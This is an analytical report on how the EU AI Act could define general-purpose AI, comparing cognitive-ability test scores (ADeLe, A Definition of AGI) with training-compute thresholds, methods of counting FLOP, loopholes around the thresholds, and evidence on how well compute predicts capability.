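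All three means assume that the steps on the scales are comparable, so that going from 3 to 4 in attention is worth as much as going from 3 to 4 in reasoning. ADeLe treats its levels as having a true zero and equal steps. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, because a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If that is right, a pass mark for each domain is safer than an average, because it only requires the levels to be in the right order.

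### Where to draw the line

Burden and colleagues don't set a threshold because, they say, the Act leaves that decision to the competent authority. They are right that their data can't settle it, since ability rises gradually from the weakest model to the strongest and nothing in the psychology marks the point at which generality becomes "significant". But whether a model qualifies depends mostly on the threshold, so the study gives the Commission a scale but leaves the central legal question open.

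They assumed thresholds between 3 and 4 to limit how many models would count as general-purpose, which is also a policy choice. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT, would fail at every threshold in that range. It would be odd for a test of generality to exclude the kind of model that made general-purpose AI familiar to the public.

The same range conflicts with the Commission's criterion for small models. Llama-3.2-3B scores 2.35, although it has about three times the one billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98. By the usual formula, a model of that size passes 10^23 FLOP if trained on more than about 5.6 trillion tokens. The two models closest to it in size on the Commission's list were trained on 12 trillion and about 10 trillion tokens. With that much data, Llama-3.2-3B would comfortably meet the Commission's criterion and still fail the cognitive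 test. To make the two agree, the regulator would have to raise the compute threshold or lower the cognitive threshold to about 2.3, which GPT-3.5-Turbo would also pass.

### Does a theory of human abilities fit machines?

Factor analysis finds the abilities in which the members of a group differ, so it misses any ability that they all have or all lack. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team explains why the method works for people, whose pattern of abilities is stable over time, but not for AI models, which change every few months. Researchers who applied such methods to language models found three underlying abilities in one case, two in another and one in a third.

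The human theory may therefore describe how people differ without describing what a machine needs to be versatile. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires "careful translation" and use it only as inspiration. ADeLe avoids factor analysis by defining its abilities in advance, so a model's score doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. However, the list of abilities depends on expert judgement.

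The ADeLe Team replies that the initial list matters little if the scores predict how models will do on new questions. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. They paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and measured how often the program gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect forecasts 1.

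| Questions to forecast | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

ADeLe's advantage thus appears on unfamiliar questions, where a regulator would need it. Its forecasts were weaker for reasoning models, scoring 0.71 for o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft's web article *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from the forecasts' score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but this score is not the percentage of forecasts that were correct. The score for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85.

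These results support ADeLe more than they support the JRC's use of it. The forecasts use all 18 scales and a rating of how easily the answer can be guessed, while the JRC test uses six scales, since two of its four domains have two parts. Some of these scales also overlap. Questions that demand a lot of conceptualisation usually demand a lot of logical reasoning too, so passing in both domains is weaker evidence of breadth than passing in two unrelated domains. Few questions demand much verbal expression, so a threshold of 4 in that ability is hard to test.

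*Nature* published the ADeLe paper in 2026, and other researchers have begun to use the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the measurement from what models can do to what they tend to do. The ADeLe Team says the first version needs updating because much stronger models have appeared since March 2025. Zhou and colleagues had already found very few good questions at level 5 and above, and o1's average of 5.33 is above the highest level the rubrics describe. These limits matter more for ranking the most advanced models than for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because the proposed thresholds for that decision are lower.

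Two alternatives appeared over the same period. Google DeepMind published a list of cognitive abilities in March 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has capability scales on which experts assign each model a level. The ADeLe Team considers these expert ratings simpler and useful for policymakers, but less robust than scores from test results. The team has an obvious interest in the comparison, but its point is sound because a provider could challenge an expert's opinion more easily than a repeatable test.

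### A rival measure: "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theory of human abilities but keeps much more of it. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten abilities worth 10% each. Three concern memory: holding information briefly, storing it for the long term and retrieving it later. The others are vision, hearing, speed, literacy, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. A model that can do all the tasks scores 100%.

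GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points out of 10 for vision and none for storing new long-term memories, such as a name it learned the day before. This standard is much higher than the Act's, which requires a wide range of tasks but not human-level ability in all of them. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model under the Act despite scoring 27%.

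The definition would also be hard to apply in law as it stands. It specifies types of task with examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a model by hand with the best tests available. That helps the definition keep up with new models, but two assessors could reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that it is an open question whether test items adapted from human psychology measure the same property in machines, and evidence that the tests work on people can't answer it.

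Another critic doubts that such tests capture everything that matters. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a language model that made a requested change and then, when asked, said it was a bad idea. The post argues that an intelligent hairdresser would not give customers the haircut they wanted and then tell them it looks awful. Separate tests of memory, reasoning and speed could easily miss this kind of failure.

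The sharpest criticism concerns the use of an arithmetic mean. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that it lets excellent mathematics make up for having no long-term memory, although a missing ability can hold back all the others. Fourati starts from a total score of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure. Using a geometric mean instead reduces the score to 16%, and a harmonic mean reduces it to zero.

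The 16% result for GPT-5 depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth of the full score. Replacing it with one thousandth would have given about 31%. The underlying objection to averaging still stands, however.

The choice of formula made almost no difference in the JRC study, but here it lowers GPT-5's score from more than half the maximum to zero, because the two studies measure different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues include some at which language models fail completely. Burden and colleagues kept four of 14 abilities, and a language model that is good at one of the four tends to be good at the others. Had they kept all 14, a text-only model would score close to zero in navigation and sensorimotor interaction, and a harmonic mean would rule out even o1.

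## How training compute is counted

Cognitive tests have no legal force, so a model's status under the AI Act still depends mainly on its training compute. Developers estimate it from the model's design or from how much they used their chips, and they must decide which computation to include.

### Counting from the model

In the usual formula for language models, 6 × parameters × training tokens, the 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to adjust the model to reduce its error. This takes about 4 FLOP per parameter, because the software calculates how the error depends on both each layer's inputs and the parameters. Erben and colleagues note that parameters the developer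 has frozen require only 4 FLOP in total, since the software can skip the calculation for changing them.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. This part grows with the length of the passage. The omission hardly matters for Llama, because Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and very long ones for only about 5% of it. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the formula does. A developer who trained mainly on very long passages would need the detailed calculation.

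DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. The others do no arithmetic on that token, so only the active ones belong in the formula. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

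This is a third of the EU threshold. With all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold. The European Commission's formula uses the total parameter count, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, it multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which again leaves out the inactive parameters.

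### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips have to wait for data and for the results of earlier steps. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, the total is

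370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

At 20% utilisation the estimate would be 2.6 × 10^23, and at 60% it would be 7.9 × 10^23. A developer can measure utilisation, but an outsider usually has to guess it.

The chip method also provides a rough check on the Llama figure. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for the largest models.

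An H100's peak speed is about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers saves time but does not lower the total. A developer who uses the 16-bit peak speed to calculate the compute of an 8-bit run will report only about half the true figure.

Chip records cover everything the chips did, but they do not show which computation counts toward the total. The parameter formula gives a count of operations for each stage of training, but it misses any stage the developer leaves out and requires details that companies often keep secret. For 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both estimates and use a mean of the two. They recommend the geometric mean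 in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex, but when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means differ by only about 1%.

The Commission lets providers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The margin makes no difference to how a model like Llama 3.1 405B is classified, but it leaves unclear whether models reported just under the threshold are actually over it. The average gap between the two methods is larger than this margin, so a provider that uses both may get two figures that cannot both be accurate to within 30%.

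### What belongs in the total

The Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Under Recital 111, this includes computation used to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as through pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and fine-tuning is later training that refines the model. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced.

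The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues count only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They exclude work whose results another developer could reuse.

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | counts | counts |
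| The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | counts under the general rule | counts |
| Training a separate model to score those attempts | does not count | does not count, unless the two models train each other |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, including rejected samples | does not count if others could reuse the data |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | does not count | does not count if others could reuse the data |
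| Training the larger model used for distillation | does not count | does not count |
| Averaging the weights of several models | counts the training of all the combined weights | counts any shared base once, plus each model's further training |
| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | counts the training of all the combined weights | counts only the model with the most compute |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | does not count if they only taught the developers something | does not count |

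Synthetic data causes the clearest disagreement. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. That compute can make up most of the total. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a model of the same size generates ten tokens for each one the developer keeps, each kept token takes 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on.

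Erben and colleagues object to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, because the rejection rate varies so much that the same piece of data could add very different amounts to the count, and because an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it. They also want to treat a company that makes its own data like one that buys it. These are good practical reasons, but the Commission's reading is closer to the law because Recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation, as they acknowledge. Oddly, the Commission's exception for public data means that the same samples add nothing to a developer's count if they are publicly accessible.

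In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task and is then updated to make the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pre-training, whereas Erben and colleagues estimate that ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. The attempts can take far more compute than the updates. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

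In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Both documents exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but they differ on the compute used to generate its outputs. Under the Commission's rule on private data, a developer should count that compute. Erben and colleagues count it when the teacher runs alongside the new model during training, but not when the teacher has written reusable text in advance.

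The gap is widest for a mixture of experts. Suppose a company combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule gives 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues' rule gives 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. They argue that combining models mostly pools existing abilities, but admit that a company could use their rule to hide compute.

They would also exempt providers from tracking minor techniques in detail if these together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. The Commission has no such exemption, but it uses the broad count only for the systemic-risk tier. For the 10^23 criterion, a developer adds up only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the compute used to generate private data counts toward the upper threshold but not the lower one.

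### Gaps in the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that let developers improve a model while staying under a compute threshold. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and is partly about the American executive order that has since lapsed.

The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, to separate disguised retraining from routine adjustment. They reason that a model's loss varies by about 1% by chance, so only a fall of about 2% is reliable evidence of improvement. If loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.15, a 2% fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. The calculation treats fine-tuning like more pre-training, although a small amount of specialised data can improve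 a narrow skill with much less compute. In the EU, Recital 111 largely resolves whether fine-tuning counts by including it.

Reusing a model is harder to regulate. A company could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a model distilled from it that stays below. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either applying the duties whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The factor of ten is their upper estimate of the compute saved. In one comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of only 2.5. The gap is still open because the Commission excludes the teacher's training compute. Basing the duties on the teacher's compute would address it without requiring an estimate of how much the developer saved.

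Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training it further, which takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. The Commission's rule on existing weights adds the original training to the total but does not adjust for this reduction. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for models enlarged this way to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

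Finally, a developer can let a model do more computation for each answer after training. By their estimate, 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about 100 times more training compute. They would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal computation per answer would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The expense of such answers limits the technique's appeal. The proposal would also make a model's legal status depend on how people run it, which customers may control as much as the developer does. For that reason, Erben and colleagues leave this computation out of the threshold, except where it forms part of training.

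### When another company modifies the model

Further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model, even after release. The Commission treats another company that modifies the model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

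For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train all its parameters on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold. It chose a relative figure because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so an absolute figure would include light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones.

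If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. This fallback is much stricter for very large models. If Meta had kept Llama's compute secret and nobody could estimate it, another company would have become a provider after about a quarter as much training as under the usual rule.

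A new provider in the lower tier only has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the upper tier's duties, including notification.

The one-third compute threshold is a poor measure of what a modification changes in a model. Another JRC study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), proposes measuring the change in behaviour. In its preferred method, testers score the model before and after the modification on the four cognitive abilities from the JRC's test of generality, then add up the absolute differences. If two abilities rise by 0.3 each, a third falls by 0.1 and the fourth stays the same, the sum is 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single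 change because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting one large modification into several small ones.

They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question, with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. This method can detect changes in a narrow field, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Two models with the same abilities can also give different answers.

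Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability scores because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. This is a weakness for the upper tier because a company could teach a model about dangerous pathogens, or train it to stop refusing harmful requests, with little effect on its general reasoning. They recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest measuring both but leave this to later work.

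The paper sets no threshold, which it treats as a policy decision. Because testing every modified model would be a burden, it suggests experiments to find out whether compute, the amount of data or other easily measured quantities predict the change in behaviour. The relationship will probably differ between techniques. Removing an ability is much easier than adding one, and storing a model's parameters with less precision can change its behaviour with hardly any training. The Commission's one-third rule is a proxy of the kind the paper suggests testing, but the Commission gives no experimental evidence for the fraction.

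### When a provider has to notify

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, so the notification may be due before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, including any training after release.

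In the notification, the provider has to give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it reached that figure. Erben and colleagues would also require the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the length of the run, so that officials could repeat the calculation.

They argue that the best time to notify is when a company commits its chips to the final run, because earlier plans are too uncertain and notice after training comes too late for preventive oversight. Their timing is inconsistent, however. In the summary they recommend notification three to four weeks before training, but in the main text they place the commitment a few days to two weeks before it. They also suggest reports after training and when the model is final, since an early notice can describe the planned run but not what the model can do. This schedule assumes a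 distinct training run. If a company trains a model continuously, it may be hard to establish when it knows that the total will pass 10^25.

### How an outsider could check the figure

The easiest check is to compare the chip estimate with the parameter estimate, and both with the energy used in training. The Commission can request the necessary documents. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, but a provider whose model is just over the threshold could get below it with a much smaller understatement. A dishonest provider could also make the figures agree, because it supplies all of them.

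Cloud companies' billing and performance records can provide independent evidence of how many chips a customer rented, how the chips were connected and how long they were used. This gives an upper limit on the compute used in the training run, though a customer could split the work between several cloud companies. The records are less useful when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same group as the cloud company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission's legal power to demand such records is unclear. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that providers could voluntarily ask their cloud company to confirm the compute figure.

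An undeclared training run is harder to find. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering, or use chip sales records and satellite images to keep a register of large computing clusters. Regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from its test results. An unusually good result may indicate a false declaration, but it may equally come from better data or distillation, so it can only justify further questions.

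Employees could report a hidden training run or a false compute figure, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them. Chips that log their own activity for inspectors would provide much stronger evidence, but the technology was not available when Erben and colleagues wrote, and a complete system would need governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world to cooperate.

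## How well training compute predicts capability

An accurate FLOP count helps a regulator only if models with higher counts can generally do more. In 2024, soon after the first compute thresholds appeared in law, Heim and Koessler argued that this connection was strong enough to use compute as a first filter, but the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that it was too uncertain and changed too fast. All three wrote before OpenAI released o1, which showed how much ability a little extra training in reasoning can add.

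### Scaling laws and the case for compute

The case for compute starts from scaling laws, which are patterns researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing their loss. To measure loss, a tester gives the model part of a text, looks up the probability it assigned to the token that comes next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over many tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 80% gives 0.22, so a lower loss means better prediction.

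According to Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, loss falls predictably, along a power law, as developers increase the size of the model, the data and the compute. A common way to write the law for compute is

loss ≈ floor + a × compute^(−b),

where the floor is the error that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Suppose that b is 0.15, the value Pistillo and Villalobos used, and that a model's loss is 1.00 above the floor. Ten times the compute brings this down to 0.71, and a hundred times to 0.50. Each tenfold increase removes less than the one before.

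More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable, so Heim and Koessler treat the number of operations used in training as a rough indicator of capability. This number is available early, and outsiders can check it. It also rises with the cost of the run, so a threshold spares small developers and covers those that can afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler don't think small differences in counting methods matter much, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year.

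The compute threshold was meant as a first filter, not a final judgment of a model's risk. A threshold should also make companies spend enough on understanding their models, and it may trigger some precautionary safeguards, provided companies can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute is less convincing now than when they made it. They recommended this partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and with one exception no more than about 14%. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, a developer can greatly improve a model while barely increasing its total training compute, whether or not the law counts the later training.

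### Hooker's small models

Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) concludes that the thresholds in the American order and the AI Act were shortsighted and likely to fail. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion and came out only seven months earlier.

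The difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in size, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. With about 3.5 trillion tokens for Falcon and 15 trillion for Llama, the usual formula gives

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute, so the example is a stronger argument against Recital 98's parameter count than against a compute threshold. A fivefold reduction in compute in seven months is still large, though. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised some relevant challenges but lacked nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and misdescribed the laws that use them.

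The two sides were partly defending different claims. One is that compute ranks models well within a period, so the models trained with the most compute in a given year are generally the most capable. The other is that a given figure, such as 10^25 FLOP, indicates the same level of ability in every year. Scaling laws support the ranking, because researchers derive them from models that differ in scale but share a training method and a type of data. They give no reason to expect a fixed figure to indicate the same ability when methods and data improve. A first filter depends mainly on the ranking, but a law with a fixed compute threshold also depends on the level of ability that the threshold indicates.

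### Better algorithms and better data

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, and it is based on more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP four years later.

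A more recent experiment separates the effect of data from that of model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

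The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. If the factors multiply, the total saving is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. After four years, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 8 × 10^23, which is five times as much as Ho and colleagues' rate implies. A regulator who wanted to adjust a compute threshold for this progress would have to choose between such estimates.

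Patel and Han's two factors may not apply to the largest models, because their compute budget was a millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. They point out that a small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully filtered text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Model design may matter more than their figure suggests, because much of the research on it made very large training runs possible.

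Improvements of this kind make models more capable for a given amount of training compute, but they don't necessarily change how models rank against each other, because every developer can use published methods and public data. Compute becomes a less accurate way to rank models when a company keeps a large improvement to itself, since its models will then be more capable than others trained with the same compute.

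### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute used to train another model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a near-copy of a 10^26 FLOP model would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold.

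That ratio probably overstates the problem for modern chatbots, because DistilBERT was a small model for language-understanding tasks. It also compares the student with its teacher, which may have used more compute than its ability required. In Pistillo and Villalobos's comparison, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute. But leading companies now routinely use distillation. Meta, for instance, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one, Behemoth.

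Text written by a stronger model has a similar effect. Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate much of the training data for its small model phi-4, which took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The AI Act may count this 25%, but even a law that does so leaves out the compute used to train GPT-4o.

### Reasoning training and computation at the time of use

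Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, largely by reinforcement learning. It can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. According to the scaling law above, using another 10% of compute on pre-training would have reduced the loss above the floor by only about 1.4%.

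OpenAI has not published the compute figures for o1, so this example relies on an informed guess. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model.

The gains are uneven across tasks. Epoch AI later found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but that progress on a test called WeirdML continued at its earlier pace. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. Therefore, no single conversion factor can translate compute for reasoning training into an equivalent amount of pre-training compute.

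In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of the pre-training compute catches up within five months, and then it can't grow much faster than the company's supply of chips. Once reasoning training makes up a large share of the total, a threshold that includes it will reflect the added compute. But the total gives every operation the same weight, so two models with equal totals may differ widely in ability depending on how their developers divided the compute.

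Reasoning models also do more computation for each answer, which the training total doesn't include. The results for o1-high reflect both the extra training and the longer reasoning. The two effects are hard to separate in the historical record because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enough computation per answer can substitute for about 100 times more training compute.

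Tools further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other software, which makes it far better at programming without any further training. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o3 with tools clearly outperforms o3 without them. Any method of counting training compute would give the same figure for both, because the model is the same.

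### Stronger models that used less compute

The leading companies' own models showed these effects by 2025. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest pre-training effort up to then, and o3 followed less than two months later. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI released in late 2026 show how far ability had diverged from the amount of pre-training. The scores below are on Anthropic's internal index, AECI, which combines many capability tests.

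| Models compared | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | roughly equal | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130, 133 and 140 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the first pair and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The other two rows come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cautions that Anthropic used different test settings to obtain the scores. The different settings might explain the three-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6, but are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

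GPT-5 probably fits the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training on a smaller model offered a better return than scaling up pre-training again. Such cases also weaken the ranking claim, since a regulator who sorted OpenAI's 2025 models by training compute would probably have put GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

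In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records. The figure includes training after pre-training, according to a forum post (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Most of these models would therefore have fallen below the 10^26 threshold that the American order of 2023 used and that Erben and colleagues recommended to the EU in 2025.

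In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest Claude models may have used more compute, and he guesses that they did. If he is right, the most capable models still come from the largest training runs, which is consistent with the ranking claim. But many models just behind them, which may be more capable than anything available a year earlier, fall below a threshold that once seemed high enough to separate the most capable models from the rest.

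### The loss data of 2026

Until recently, outsiders knew little about how the loss (prediction error) of leading commercial models was changing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published measurements for the company's base models, the versions before reasoning training and other refinements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so prediction error is the quantity to track.

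METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that had been kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

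According to scaling laws, if compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's reduction in loss should be smaller than the last. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that compute grew much faster than before, that each operation achieved more, or that something had held the earlier models back.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from an improvement with the larger GPT-4.5. A forum comment, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the break in the trend to OpenAI's failure to scale up pre-training for two years. When the company solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a larger supply of chips all at once. On this account, the steep line mostly reflects catching up, so it is not a reliable basis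 for long-range forecasts.

Some of the pattern may also be due to the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which affects loss per token. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz mentions both problems but doubts that they explain the shape of the curve.

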